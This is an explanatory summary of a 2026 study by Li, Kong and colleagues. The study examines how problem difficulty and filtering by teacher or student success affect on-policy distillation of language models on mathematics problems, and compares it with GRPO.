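*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies how problem difficulty affects on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model evaluates every token, or small piece of text, in it. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. Unlike reinforcement learning from rewards, this training doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct, so the signal doesn't vanish and the student can learn even from a problem that neither model can solve.

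Li and colleagues trained students on one of three sets of 25,000 mathematics problems: problems the teacher had solved in all four attempts, problems it had never solved, or problems chosen at random. For every pair of teacher and student, the three sets led to nearly the same final accuracy.

Li and colleagues trained student models on about 8,000 problems, either all at grade-school level or all from the hardest part of an advanced collection. Both sets improved the models less than a diverse mixture of the same size did, but still gave more than 80 percent of the mixture's improvement.

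They also tried filtering problems by the student's own success during training. Keeping only unsolved problems or only mastered ones didn't improve on using them all. Leaving out the mastered problems and keeping the rest raised average accuracy by 0.6 points for one pair of models and 0.4 for another.

The contrast between distillation and GRPO suggests that much of the benefit of choosing problems by difficulty comes from avoiding groups of answers that give no signal. If so, difficulty should matter less as researchers find other ways to get feedback from failed attempts. But distillation also differs from GRPO in other ways, and it needs a teacher better than the student, which the developers of the strongest models may not have.
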